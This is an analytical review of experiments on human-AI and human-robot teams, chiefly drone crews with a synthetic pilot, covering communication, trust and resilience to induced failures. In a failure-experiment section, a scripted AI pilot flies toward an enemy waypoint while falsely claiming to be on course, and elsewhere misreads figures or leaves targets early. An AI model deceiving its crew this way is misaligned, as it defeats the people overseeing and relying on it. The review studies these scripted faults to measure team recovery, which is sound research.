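The members of a drone crew, unlike the two cooks in Zhang and colleagues' burger kitchen, sit apart and look at different instruments, so they have to tell one another what is happening. A good partner model should make this easier, because a teammate who can predict what information you will need can send it before you ask.

### Pushing and pulling information

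Researchers use "pushing" to mean sending information without being asked, and "pulling" to mean asking for it. A single pass over a target can involve both. The navigator pushes by telling the pilot that the next target requires an altitude between 1,000 and 2,000 feet. The pilot then pushes by telling the photographer that it will fly at 1,500 feet. The photographer needs longer than usual to focus, so she pulls by asking how long the pilot can stay at that height, and the pilot answers. Once she has her picture, she pushes again by telling both teammates. If she forgot, one of them would have to ask her.

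Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, describe the best order for the team's messages as information, then negotiation, then feedback. The navigator informs the pilot, the pilot and photographer agree on altitude and airspeed, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good.

Better prediction can either raise or lower the number of messages. Suppose that on 30 of 100 passes the photographer needs to know how long the pilot will hold its height. If she asks, it takes two messages and she has to wait for the answer. If the pilot tells her unprompted, it takes one message, which is wasted when she doesn't need it.

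| What the pilot does | Messages in 100 passes | Times the photographer waits |
|---|---|---|
| Answers when asked | 60 | 30 |
| Tells her on every pass | 100 | 0 |
| Tells her only when she needs it | 30 | 0 |

Only the pilot in the last row needs an accurate model of the photographer. But a pilot that can't tell when she needs the information may still do well to send it every time. Let m be the cost of a message in time and attention, d the cost of waiting for a reply, and p the probability that she needs the information. Pushing costs m, while leaving her to ask costs p(2m + d) on average. The pilot should therefore push whenever

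p > m/(2m + d)

The threshold is one half if there is no penalty for waiting, and falls to one tenth if the penalty for waiting is eight times the penalty for sending a message. At that lower threshold, the pilot should send a lot of information that turns out to be unnecessary.

Delays in reading messages can hurt the performance of a crew that communicates by text. Cooke and colleagues compared ten all-human crews who spoke over headsets with ten who used text chat. On average, a typed message went unread for 10.5 seconds, so a question and its answer would take about 21 seconds, plus the time to type them. Crews that read their messages sooner scored higher, though greater skill may explain both. The speaking crews had higher average scores on every mission, but the difference was not statistically significant.

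A teammate can correctly predict what information another needs but send it too late to prevent the question. One problem on the researchers' checklist is a pilot that asks for the next waypoint just as the navigator sends it.

### A drone crew with a synthetic pilot

The Air Force Research Laboratory built a software pilot, called a synthetic teammate, for these crews. It was a cognitive model, a program that imitates the steps of human memory, perception and action. It predates today's language models and worked very differently from them. It had about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and it could write text messages and read them even when they contained misspellings.

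In 120 test runs with simple programs in the other two roles, the synthetic pilot scored 889 points, compared with an average of 767 for human pilots. Cooke and colleagues still expected it to be worse at teamwork than at working independently. They predicted that it would send and request information at the wrong times, give poor back-up, fail to adapt to differences between teammates and interrupt at bad moments.

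Such weaknesses in one member can change how the whole crew communicates, especially if that member is the pilot. The navigator sends information to the pilot, who has to agree on altitude and speed with the photographer. Suppose the pilot never reports that it has levelled off. The photographer has to ask on each pass, and the aircraft may fly past the target while she waits for an answer. She then needs a second pass, but the navigator has already sent the next waypoint and has to ask whether she has finished. Even if both people are good at anticipating each other's needs, they now spend their time asking and answering questions.

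People might also communicate differently just because they believe the pilot is a machine. To test this, Cooke and colleagues ran 20 crews in which the pilot was always a person in another room, but told the navigator and photographer in half of the crews that the pilot was synthetic. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) had reported from preliminary observations that teammates ignored the supposed machine and sent it terse messages. In the final data, crews who believed the pilot was synthetic exchanged about 109 messages per mission and the others about 102, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their performance scores were also similar. But the researchers counted messages regardless of length, so the totals can't show whether people were terse.

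McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, compared human-autonomy teams with all-human ones. Ten crews had an inexperienced human pilot, ten had a human expert and ten had a synthetic pilot. Bibyk, Blaha and Myers (2021), in *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium*, describe this design and reanalyse the crews' messages. Crews with the expert performed best and were the only ones to improve over the first four missions. The expert could have helped by anticipating teammates' needs or just by flying better, so the comparison does not show how much anticipation contributed.

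The synthetic pilot could not connect references across several messages, so the researchers told all 30 crews to put everything about a waypoint into one message: its name, its type, any limits on altitude and speed, and the radius within which the aircraft had to pass. This kept the three conditions comparable, but it meant that the software's limits also affected how the all-human crews communicated.

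Navigators did more than the rule required. About 90 per cent of their messages covered speed, altitude and radius, even when a waypoint had no limit on speed or altitude. In an earlier experiment in which crews spoke freely, the figure was 40 to 50 per cent. Nearly all navigators under the rule also listed speed first, then altitude, then radius, probably because the example in their instructions did, although the synthetic pilot could interpret them in other orders. Bibyk and colleagues see this as a sign of how hard it is to give people an accurate idea of what a synthetic teammate can do.

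The rule may also have hurt performance. Ten crews in an earlier experiment, who used text chat without any such rule, improved more over four missions than the ten crews with an inexperienced human pilot, and the difference was statistically significant. Bibyk and colleagues suggest that a routine works less well if a crew has not developed it for itself. However, the crews took part in different experiments, neither of which was designed to answer this question. Navigators who were free to split information across several messages rarely did, so losing that option alone probably did little harm.

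### Emergency teams with AI members

Adding a second AI member leaves even fewer people who can pick up on an unspoken goal. *Let's Think Together!* describes an experiment with three-member teams in NeoCITIES, a simulation in which teams allocate scarce resources to emergencies under time pressure. The teams had zero, one or two AI members.

In all of these teams, members gradually developed a common understanding, and communication sped this up. Teams with AI members benefited especially from messages about actions and from stating their goals explicitly. This may be because people normally infer part of a teammate's plan. A person who hears "send the fire engine north" may guess that the speaker wants to keep the southern route free for an ambulance, but an AI member may need to be told.

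People in the mixed teams trusted their AI teammates less and felt that the team had less shared understanding. Measures of how similar the members' mental models were gave inconsistent results, so we cannot attribute the lower trust simply to a lack of shared understanding. Members' impressions of how much understanding they shared may also be inaccurate.

In *When robots reshape teams*, Spenceley and Mehta (2026) held the information from the navigator constant and changed only whether it appeared to come from a person or a robot. Pairs of participants searched a virtual building for victims in three-minute trials. The mission commander made the decisions and logged the victims, while the safety officer watched for dangerous gas. The third member, the navigator, was either a member of the research team posing as a participant or a robot controlled by a hidden experimenter, an arrangement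 known as a Wizard of Oz study.

In both conditions, the navigator never volunteered information and gave directions only when the commander or safety officer asked for suggestions. The suggestions came from the same set in both conditions, yet commanders trusted the robot significantly less than the human navigator. Safety officers' trust did not differ significantly, perhaps because they interacted less with the navigator.

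Teams also stopped for longer to discuss what to do next, averaging 6.2 seconds with the robot and 1.0 second with the human. They could obtain the same information in both cases, so a lack of information cannot explain the extra talk. Spenceley and Mehta suggest that less trusting commanders spent more effort checking the robot and working out where the team was. But the researchers had planned to treat frequent requests about following the navigator as a sign of low trust, and commanders did not make significantly more of these requests with the robot.

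Another possible explanation is that commanders trusted the human navigator more because they had already met. Before the searches, the navigator and the two participants spent five to ten minutes introducing themselves and planning a picnic together. The experimenters could have ruled out this explanation by introducing the robot in the same way or leaving out the picnic planning.

Teams found an average of 4.72 victims with the human navigator and 4.21 with the robot. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only about 20 teams (the paper gives both 21 and 22), the experiment could easily have missed a real disadvantage of the robot. The reported test statistic implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.3 fewer victims with the robot to 0.3 more.

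Spenceley and Mehta also recorded the commander's and safety officer's brain activity. At a few electrodes, the two people's signals were slightly more synchronised when they worked with the robot, for example 0.382 compared with 0.373 on a scale from 0 to 1. Teams with more synchrony found fewer victims. The researchers interpret this as a hidden drawback of working with a robot, but they tested many electrodes and frequencies without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

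### Working with a language model

In the largest of these experiments, people who worked with an AI agent sent more messages and produced more. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work either with another person or with an agent based on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to create advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Partners could chat, edit text, and choose or generate pictures on a shared screen. The software prompted the agent every ten seconds to decide whether to act. Only people could submit an advertisement. Participants did not learn until afterwards whether their partner had been human.

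People with an AI partner sent 56 per cent more messages, produced 50 per cent more advertisements per worker and made 73 per cent fewer edits to the text themselves. Many of their messages were therefore probably instructions, such as "make the headline shorter", that replaced their own work. Messages could get the work done in this task, whereas in the drone crew they usually take time away from flying or photographing.

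The productivity figure is per worker, and a human pair counts as two workers, so it doesn't compare the output of whole teams. If each person in a pair produces two advertisements, the pair produces four, while one person with an agent produces three. Human pairs thus made about a third more advertisements per team. Ju and Aral also had no group of people working alone, so they couldn't measure how much the agent added to one person's output.

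People outside the teams rated the text from human-AI teams 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the pictures 0.14 points lower. The advertisements from human-AI teams were also more like one another. When Ju and Aral ran a sample of about 2,000 advertisements on the social network X, those from the two kinds of team performed similarly overall.

The content of messages mattered as well as their volume. The share of messages about the task or how to do it was 24 per cent higher in human-AI teams than in human pairs, while the share of social and emotional messages was 23 per cent higher in human pairs. More talk about the task was associated with better advertisements in human-AI teams, and more social talk with higher productivity in human pairs.

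Ju and Aral explain this by saying that people need rapport and reassurance to work well together, while an AI agent does not. But they assigned only the partners at random, not the style of conversation. Someone with a clear idea for an advertisement may write more about the task and also produce better work. People who recognised that their partner was an AI also wrote more about the task, which would fit the idea that they had a better model of their partner. But writing about the task may instead have helped them recognise the AI, because the way it responded to orders may have shown what it was.

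A short, prompt message can still fail because it is unclear. *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment in which 126 people planned and wrote an astronomy column with either a trained confederate or an AI agent based on a DeepSeek model. At one point the partner left out something important, such as a response to part of a plan. At another, the partner gave a vague reply, such as "This option still needs consideration".

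The regressions show worse results for ambiguity than for omissions, although the abstract emphasizes the harm from omissions by AI partners. Ambiguous messages were associated with lower ratings of communication and poorer performance. The effect on the ratings was larger with an AI partner, but the evidence for a larger effect on performance was weaker (p = 0.079).

The design makes even these results hard to interpret. Each person encountered both kinds of error but wrote only one article and filled in the questionnaire on trust and communication only once, at the end, so it is unclear how the analysis could attribute a poor article or a low rating to one error rather than the other. The paper also describes four groups of 32 people, which fits neither the total of 126 nor a design in which everyone encountered both errors. Much of what the AI partner wrote came from a script, so the results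 provide little evidence of how often a language model would make either error.

The idea behind the experiment still helps explain pushing and pulling. People can pull missing information only if they notice that it is missing. If a navigator sends a waypoint without the altitude, the pilot can ask for it. But if the navigator writes "keep it fairly low", the pilot may descend to 1,000 feet without realising that the photographer needs 500.

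An omission can be just as hard to notice, depending on a crew's habits. In the drone experiments, some navigators left out limits that did not apply and expected the pilot to infer this. The pilot in such a crew cannot tell whether the navigator forgot an altitude limit or there was none. A crew that always lists speed, altitude and radius will notice the gap. The fixed format that may have slowed crews down could therefore also protect them from missing an omission.

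### Trust when the conversation breaks down

Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, ran a small experiment in which two versions of a robot had about the same number of exchanges with people, but people trusted them to very different degrees. Participants worked with a small mobile robot called Misty to solve a mystery. They first had to identify a suspect among 24 pictures by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. They then searched technical logs for a missing robot's location, with Misty's help if they wanted it.

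The responsive version offered help and encouragement when its software inferred from the conversation that someone was hesitating or frustrated. The neutral version answered questions and checked in briefly after long silences. Both versions ran without a hidden operator, so participants also experienced the software's delays and mistakes.

The main analysis covered 24 of the 29 participants. On one questionnaire, people rated their trust in the responsive robot at 67 out of 100 and in the neutral robot at 39. On another, the ratings were 77 and 59. Conversations averaged 33 exchanges with the responsive robot and 34 with the neutral one, but the responsive robot offered encouragement in 36 per cent of exchanges, while the neutral robot never did. The responsive robot gave helpful guidance in 84 per cent of exchanges, compared with 68 per cent for the neutral robot.

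This better guidance may have justified some of the additional trust. With the responsive robot, 9 of 14 people identified the suspect, compared with 3 of 10 with the neutral robot, but with so few people this difference was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was 66 per cent with the responsive robot and 60 per cent with the neutral one, which was also not a significant difference. Trust was more closely related to how often the robot expressed empathy than to how well people did. An encouraging robot could therefore gain trust that its abilities don't warrant, and this experiment can't separate the effect of encouragement from that of useful help.

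Heron and Lau excluded five sessions in which speech recognition failed in more than 60 per cent of exchanges. Without them, the responsive robot's advantage was about 15 points on one questionnaire and 13 on the other, after adjusting for people's prior attitudes to robots and whether they were native English speakers. When they included the five sessions, the advantage fell to about 7 points on both questionnaires, and the 95 per cent intervals contained zero.

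A robot that infers people's needs from what they say can't do so when it fails to recognise their words. It may keep offering encouragement that no longer fits the situation. This is a plausible reason for the smaller advantage, but five sessions, only two of them with the responsive robot, are too few to establish it. Heron and Lau also tested directly whether the advantage shrank as communication got worse. The estimated advantage did shrink, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no change or an increase.

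### Do better partner models mean fewer messages?

People who work together often need fewer words over time. Bibyk and colleagues describe a task by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs in which one person tells another how to arrange cards showing abstract figures. At first, the speaker might describe a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stretched out in front. After several rounds, "the ice skater" is enough. Schober and Clark found that people who overheard the whole conversation but could not join in were worse at arranging the cards than the listener taking part, evidently because they had no chance to check what they had understood.

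Drone crews did not follow this pattern. In the earlier experiment with text chat, navigators became more likely to mention all three items, and in the speech experiment the proportion stayed about the same. Bibyk and colleagues had thought that navigators might gradually stop mentioning limits that did not apply. A short label works for the ice skater because the card never changes, but the numbers for each waypoint are new, so even a navigator who knows the pilot well has to send them.

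The 20 crews with a human pilot changed in a different way. As they gained experience, people more often reported their own status without being asked and less often asked about their teammates' status. This would be expected if they were getting better at predicting one another's needs. But the total number of messages did not change significantly. Crews exchanged about 97 on the first mission, 115 on the third and 102 on the fifth.

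People may have learned about their particular teammates, or only that any photographer needs to know the altitude. Changing partners would help to show which, as it would for people and robots that train together.

Among the same crews, those that sent more messages tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.34, though with 20 crews this was not statistically significant. The result gives no reason to assume that more communication is better. Even a stronger correlation would not show that sending more messages lowers scores, since a crew in difficulty may need to talk more. Telling such a crew to send fewer messages could make its problems worse.

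Ratings of the timing and content of messages were more closely related to success. After each target, an experimenter rated from 1 to 5 whether the right information had reached the right person clearly and in time. Crews with higher ratings performed significantly better (p = 0.002). But the ratings came after the crew had photographed the target, so a good photograph may have raised them.

Cooke and her co-workers conclude from years of drone experiments that a team's effectiveness depends more on how its members interact than on what each of them knows. They call this theory interactive team cognition. A crew may have divided its knowledge perfectly among its members and still fail because nobody sends the right message.

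## Experiments that make the AI teammate fail

A drone crew that communicates well on ordinary passes may still cope badly when something breaks, so experimenters cause a breakdown at a known moment and watch how the crew responds. *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience* (Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) reports two such experiments with crews of a navigator, a photographer and a pilot. Volunteers took the first two roles and believed that the pilot was an AI agent, but a trained experimenter in another room played the pilot from a script. This Wizard of Oz arrangement let the researchers expose every crew to the same mistake at the same point, which is hard to do with real software.

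### Blank screens and a faulty pilot

In the first experiment, 22 crews each flew ten 40-minute missions, in two sessions one to two weeks apart. Nothing failed in the first mission. Each later mission contained one equipment failure, which Grimm and colleagues call an automation failure, and one failure by the agent, which they call an autonomy failure. A crew overcame a failure if it still got a good photograph of the target in question.

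| Failure | What went wrong | What the crew had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment, 300 seconds | The photographer could no longer see the current and next waypoint, or the time, distance and direction to the target | Get the information from teammates |
| Equipment, 420 seconds | The pilot could not see or enter altitude and airspeed | Supply the pilot with the information |
| Equipment, 420 seconds | The pilot also lost the time, distance and direction to the target | Supply all of it |
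| Agent, 420 seconds | The pilot kept asking for information it already had | Notice, and send the information again |
| Agent, 420 seconds | The pilot left for the next target before the photographer had time for a good picture | Notice, and tell it to go back |
| Agent, 420 seconds | The pilot misread a message about altitude or airspeed | Repeat the correct figures until it changed its settings |

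Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, describe an experiment with the same design, apparently with the same 22 crews. They used the timing of messages to estimate how long each crew took to work out a new way of proceeding and put it into practice. Crews were more resilient when equipment failed than when the agent did. Agent failures can be harder to notice. A photographer whose screen goes blank knows at once that something is wrong, but when the AI pilot asks again for an altitude that the navigator has already sent, the first message may just have been lost.

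Demir and colleagues offer three explanations: equipment failures were more explicit, people needed longer to recognise the agent's odd behaviour, or people trusted the agent too much and let the failure go on. The last two involve a partner model. A photographer can recognise that the pilot is turning too early only if she knows when it normally turns. They did not test the explanations against one another.

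The crews also faced each of the six failures two to four times. An early turn is unexpected the first time, but by the third the photographer may have a routine for it, and the experiment then measures practice as much as resilience.

### Measuring a recovery

Counting the failures a crew overcame doesn't measure how quickly it overcame them, so Grimm and colleagues also scored each crew's efficiency at every target. A crew starts each target with 1,000 points, loses one for every second the aircraft spends within range, and loses another 200 if it fails to take the photograph.

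Their recovery score, which they call the ground truth resilience score, is the efficiency at the next target minus the efficiency at the target where the failure happened. A crew whose efficiency goes from 400 to 900 has a recovery score of 500, while a crew that stays at 900 gets 0, as does one that stays at 300. A robust crew and a poor one can therefore get the same score, and the highest scores go to crews that did badly when the failure happened and well at the next target.

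Other measures follow the crew second by second. The software recorded 39 signals: nine for messages, nine for the aircraft and 21 for the controls. Each combination of signals counts as one state of the system. The navigator writing to the pilot while the aircraft climbs is one state, and the same message while the aircraft flies level is another. Entropy measures how varied these states are within a window of 120 seconds, which moves forward one second at a time:

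entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the window that the system spends in a given state, and the sum runs over all states that occur. If the system stays in one state, entropy is 0 bits. If it spends 30 seconds in each of four states, entropy is 2 bits. If it spends 90 seconds in one state and 10 in each of three others, entropy is about 1.2 bits.

Grimm and colleagues interpret a rise in entropy as reorganisation, in which the crew leaves its routine and interacts in new ways. But variety can also come from confusion, and a crew that tries one thing after another may have higher entropy than one that finds the answer immediately. The software also did not analyse the content of messages, so a navigator produces the same signal whether the altitude they send is right or wrong.

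They also measured how novel the reorganisation was. An algorithm finds earlier moments with a similar level of entropy and averages what happened over the 20 seconds after each to make a forecast. Novelty is the difference between this forecast and what the crew does now.

Grimm and colleagues took three times from each of these two curves, all counted from the start of the failure. The first response is when the curve first goes beyond a statistical threshold, the peak change is when it reaches its most extreme value, and settling is when it is last beyond the threshold. For example, a curve might cross the threshold after 70 seconds, peak at 95 and drop back for good at 130. Grimm and colleagues treat these as the times a crew needs to start responding, to adapt and to recover.

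Each failure's threshold came from the data for that same failure. This ensured that every failure would yield all three times, even if the crew ignored it, because any curve has some values that are more extreme than the rest. A threshold from the mission without failures would have shown whether the crew had changed its behaviour at all. The 120-second window also makes the timing less precise, since a 300-second failure fits only two and a half windows that don't overlap.

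### Did faster crews do better?

Entropy was higher during failures than in routine flight, and it was highest when the AI pilot failed. Some of this rise probably came from the failures themselves. A pilot that keeps asking for the altitude adds messages, and one that sets the wrong altitude puts the aircraft into unusual states, whatever its two human teammates do. The rise was about the same in high-, medium- and low-performing crews, although Grimm and colleagues had expected it to be larger in the better ones.

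The researchers' main hypothesis was that crews with shorter response times would perform better. They tested it with 192 correlations, one for each combination of two kinds of failure, two curves, four outcome scores, four sets of signals (messages, aircraft, controls and all together) and three times. Of these, 32 were statistically significant, while about ten would be expected by chance alone.

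Seven of the 32 correlations involved the recovery score. Of the other 25, only 12 had the expected sign. In the remaining 13, all from equipment failures, slower crews did better. The results for agent failures were more consistent, since all seven significant correlations with performance had the expected sign.

To avoid reading too much into weak results, Grimm and colleagues concentrate on the three correlations stronger than 0.3. When the agent failed, crews whose aircraft signals changed sooner were more efficient at that target, with correlations of −0.32 to −0.33. Correlations of this size account for about a tenth of the variation in efficiency.

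These three correlations are nearly one result. They use the first response, peak change and settling times from the same curve, and the correlations are almost equal, probably because the extreme values came in a single short burst. If so, the curve did not separate starting to respond from adapting and recovering. The aircraft signals may also overlap with the efficiency score, because a crew that gets its picture quickly sends the aircraft on its way sooner, which changes its heading and perhaps its height. Another limitation is that the hidden experimenter flew the aircraft.

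The p-values are probably too small as well, because the analysis included each crew several times. One reported correlation has 140 degrees of freedom, although there were only 22 crews. A crew's results across several failures are not independent, since a skilled crew will tend to do well in all of them.

The recovery score correlated positively with the three times in agent failures, from 0.20 to 0.30, so slower crews tended to have higher recovery scores. Grimm and colleagues explain that fast crews were robust and had little to recover from, while slow crews lost efficiency and then regained it. In support, they cite a correlation of −0.63 between efficiency at the affected target and the recovery score.

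That correlation is weak support, because the way the score is calculated would produce it anyway. The recovery score subtracts efficiency at the affected target, so low efficiency there raises the score. If efficiency at the two targets varied equally and was unrelated, the correlation would be −0.71. The positive correlations with the three times could arise in the same way. If slow crews did worse than others at the affected target but equally well at the next one, their recovery scores would be higher even if nothing about the failure carried over.

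Looking at both targets is a better guide, and Grimm and colleagues also did this for the crews of both experiments. The most common pattern, found in 29 crews, was high efficiency at both targets. Another 19 usually did poorly at both, and nine did poorly at the first but well at the second. No crew usually did well during the failure and poorly afterwards. These counts are approximate at best, because they add up to 57 and only 52 crews took part. They suggest that crews more often kept going through a failure, or struggled throughout, than dipped and recovered.

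### Harder failures

The second experiment had 30 crews and five missions in a single session. The later missions included new failures that each happened only once, which makes them better tests of how a crew handles a surprise.

- In the hybrid failure, the pilot could not see its altitude and airspeed, and it also left the target too early. The crew had to supply the figures and call the pilot back.
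- In the communication cut, the photographer's messages no longer reached the pilot, although the pilot could still write to her. She had to send them through the navigator.
- In the power failure, the crew's screens went dark one after another. Members had to pass on the settings for the target before the screens that showed them went off.
- In the cyberattack, the pilot flew towards an enemy waypoint while claiming to be on course. Someone had to notice and report it to an intelligence officer, whom an experimenter played.

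Crews with shorter times tended to perform better in the hybrid failure, the power failure and the cyberattack, with significant correlations between −0.36 and −0.53. The communication cut, which most clearly required a new route for information, produced no significant correlations.

The second experiment did not reproduce the main result of the first. In the ordinary agent failures, shorter times were no longer associated with higher efficiency at the target, and slower crews had higher overall mission scores (0.26 to 0.33). The second experiment had far fewer observations of such failures, so it could have missed a real effect on efficiency.

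The relevant signals also varied with the type of failure. In the hybrid failure, most of the significant correlations involved messages. In the power failure, most involved the system as a whole, and in the cyberattack, the aircraft or the whole system. Grimm and colleagues suggest that crews adapt differently to each failure, which is plausible because only some failures force people to reroute messages. But chance would also produce a varying pattern across so many correlations. If they tested the same combinations for all six types of failure, they calculated 576 correlations, of which about 29 would be significant by chance. They list 41 as significant.

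The size of the correlations is not much reassurance either, because with about 30 crews a correlation has to reach roughly 0.36 to be significant, so every significant result looks fairly strong. Future experiments could choose one set of signals and one time in advance and test only those.

### Coaching the crew or warning it about the pilot

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared the 30 crews by how they had trained before their missions. There were three types of training, with ten crews in each group.

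The first group was coached in coordination, using slides that explained what information each member had and encouraged people to share what mattered. In the training mission, the pilot set an example by sending and requesting information early. If something it needed had not arrived, it asked after 20 seconds, compared with 60 in the other groups. Johnson and colleagues expected the coaching to help when equipment failed, because the crew would need to share information quickly.

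The second group had trust-calibration training. The slides warned that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and that people would have to be persistent with it. In the training mission the pilot responded late, and a researcher prompted people to resend their messages. Johnson and colleagues expected this group to cope better when the pilot failed. The control group had the standard training and filler material.

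| Compared with the control group | Coordination coaching | Trust calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment failures overcome | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Agent failures overcome | More | No significant difference |
| Efficiency at targets | Higher | No significant difference |
| Messages that gave information, per request | More | No significant difference |
| "I trusted the pilot", after the last mission | No significant difference | Higher |
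| Longer trust questionnaire | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Johnson and colleagues had predicted a benefit from coaching in equipment failures, but found one only in agent failures, where they had not predicted it. They suggest that the crews had practised only the routine sequence of messages for a photograph. Sending those messages promptly helps if the pilot has misunderstood something, but a broken link or blank screen may require information from a teammate who doesn't usually provide it. With ten crews per group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit in equipment failures.

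When the pilot misunderstood a message, people needed to send it again, and the calibration group had practised almost exactly that. Yet the group overcame no more agent failures than the control group. Johnson and colleagues point out that only the pilot could fly the aircraft, so people had to work with it or give up on the target. How much they trusted the pilot could therefore hardly change how much they relied on it. Calibrated trust is more useful to an analyst who can either accept an AI system's answer or study the picture herself.

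The warning was also very general, because it didn't specify when the pilot would make mistakes. It was like telling the analyst in the earlier example of the 100 pictures that her system is right 80 per cent of the time, without mentioning its mistakes at dusk.

Trust in the calibration group stayed about the same from the first mission to the last, despite the failures in between. Johnson and colleagues see this as a sign that people had realistic expectations from the start. But they report a difference between the groups only after the last mission, so there is little direct evidence that the warning lowered expectations at the beginning. Trust can also be stable without being calibrated, and they did not compare trust with what the pilot could do in particular situations. They found no significant effect on the longer questionnaire, which covered the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill.

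Only the coached crews overcame more of the pilot's failures than the control group did, yet after the last mission they trusted the pilot less than the calibration crews did. Higher trust in an agent is therefore a poor sign that a crew can handle the agent's mistakes.

The coaching may have worked by creating a habit rather than a better partner model. In training, the pilot asked for missing information after 20 seconds, but in the missions it went back to its slower routine. Anything the coached crews had learned about its timing was therefore out of date, yet they still did better. However, the slides had also taught them what their teammates needed to know, which is part of a partner model. An experiment to separate these explanations would need one group with only the slides and another with only the pilot's example.

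Johnson and colleagues measured communication with the anticipation ratio, the number of messages that give information divided by the number that request it. A high ratio is usually considered good, but during a failure a request may be the right response. For example, a photographer whose display has gone blank has to ask for the distance to the target, which lowers the ratio. A related study of drone crews with a simulated AI pilot found that requests for information were particularly important to success during failures. The best crews also adjusted their communication more closely to the complexity of each failure.

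Grimm and colleagues also looked for effects of the training by calculating their correlations separately for each group. In equipment failures, coached crews had higher mission scores if their communication took longer to change (correlations of 0.56 to 0.64), while crews in the calibration group did better if it changed sooner (−0.52 to −0.67). In agent failures, the only significant results were for the coached crews, whose recovery scores were higher if their use of the controls changed sooner. The paper lists no such correlations for the control group.

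The researchers conclude that the coached crews appear more resilient because their response times were related to outcomes in both kinds of failure. But a correlation within a group does not show how resilient the group is. If coaching had made all ten crews recover equally fast, speed would not correlate with performance, even though the training had fully succeeded. The comparison of failures overcome is better evidence of resilience.

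### What the crews knew about the pilot

Neither paper reports measuring a partner model. The researchers recorded messages, controls, the aircraft's movements, photographs and trust, but they did not ask the photographer what she expected the pilot to do next. A crew may have recovered quickly because its members understood the pilot well, or because they were good at the task, communicated clearly or checked everything out of habit.

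The pilot had no model of its partner either. It followed a script for when to send messages and how to fly, and it did not learn from working with a particular photographer. The crews therefore did not have mutual models, and the link between such models and resilience is an inference from the finding that communication and practice seem to help.

A small change to the design would test at least the human side of that link. Before each pass in the early missions, experimenters could ask the photographer how long the pilot will hold its position and what it will do if she sends nothing. In a later mission, the pilot would leave too early. If partner models help, photographers who predicted the pilot's behaviour better should notice the fault sooner, even among crews that are equally efficient in routine flight. To test whether knowing the pilot also helps after the fault is noticed, experimenters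 could tell half of the crews about the fault as soon as it starts.

The results are also limited by the lack of all-human crews for comparison. Grimm and colleagues found that crews changed their behaviour during failures, but could not tell whether people with a human pilot would have changed more, or more usefully. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a scoping review, reports that human-autonomy teams have difficulty reorganising when they face novel challenges, and suggests that they may be more rigid than human teams.

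The experiments also predate today's language-model agents; Grimm had already analysed both experiments in his 2020 thesis, *Dynamical Analysis and Modeling of Team Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*. Apart from the deliberate failures, the hidden experimenter imitated an older software pilot with limited language, and crews had written guides on how to communicate with it. Crews can see that something is wrong when a pilot asks the same question three times, but a language model might misread the altitude and reply with a fluent confirmation, much as the flawed plans in He and colleagues' study looked as tidy as the sound ones. The photographer would then have to notice the mistake from the aircraft's behaviour.

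### A scripted emergency in space

In the drone experiments, two people could usually fix a failure by sending a few messages to a pilot they knew. A space mission may involve many more people and machines, long distances and delays in communication. *An AI Manager System to Mitigate Coordination Challenges for Distributed Human-Machine Teaming*, by Cooke, Gorman and Liljenstolpe, describes a simulation that included mission control, a lunar colony, orbiters around the Moon and Mars, two astronauts on the International Space Station and a Mars rover. To choose realistic problems, the researchers interviewed three astronauts, two astrogeologists and four people with experience of space robotics.

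In the scenario, an asteroid damaged the lunar colony, and its human member had to rebuild equipment, represented by Lego bricks, to preserve the oxygen supply. An astronaut, played by someone in a virtual-reality headset, came loose from the space station. The colony also had an untrustworthy robot, played by a person.

*Observing resilient performance in space-based teaming mission using digital technologies* (2025) reports that the measures from the drone experiments could distinguish a resilient team from a less resilient one. In the resilient run, communication responded to the problems and settled sooner. However, the eight participants were members of the research team and followed scripted responses. In the resilient run they dealt with the problems promptly, and in the other they delayed or ignored them for a time while continuing their routine tasks.

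The simulation therefore tests the measurement method, showing that the entropy curve can detect a difference in timing that the researchers built in. It doesn't show that resilient teams behave this way, or why some teams might be more resilient than others. It also can't show how people respond to an unreliable machine, because the responses to the untrustworthy robot were scripted.

The researchers also measured influence, using average mutual information, which expresses how much one can infer about the state of the whole system from the state of one part, such as a single radio channel. In the resilient run, the channel from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to the Mars orbiter was among the ten most influential but not among the ten most used. The 2025 paper describes influence as a more sensitive measure than the frequency of communication, but this judgement is also based on scripted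 runs.

Cooke and her co-authors hope that an AI manager could one day monitor such signals, detect when a team is in trouble and suggest a remedy, perhaps through a language model. The manager would need a model of the whole team's normal behaviour. They acknowledge that serious disturbances are rare even in real operations, so a learning system would have few examples, and that researchers have had to work out separately for each application what a change in the measures means in practice. *A Distributed Teaming Testbed for Human-Machine Collaboration in Futuristic Space Missions* (Zahmat Doost, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also proposes models that would predict failures. In the drone experiments, entropy rose about as much in poor crews as in good ones, so a manager could not use an alarm based on it to identify which crew needs help.

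### Teams in ground vehicles

In *Resilience in Human–AI–Robot Teams*, Lematta, Graham and colleagues (2021) exposed recruited participants to unexpected problems in simulated ground vehicles. Teams of three searched for soldiers and obstacles in the video game *Minecraft*. In the first mission, one vehicle was immobilised until the other came to repair it. In the second, the crew of one vehicle could see only three blocks ahead while the team was taking a civilian to a helicopter.

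The published abstract compares two teams that took about the same time to recover from the first problem. One recovered from the second in 278 seconds and the other in 841. Lematta and colleagues then examined how the teams took turns in conversation, including when nothing was going wrong. In the faster team, more and less orderly periods of turn-taking tended to alternate, while the slower team's pattern was close to random. The researchers suggest that a resilient team may control how it organises itself, and that it might be possible to detect this before a crisis.

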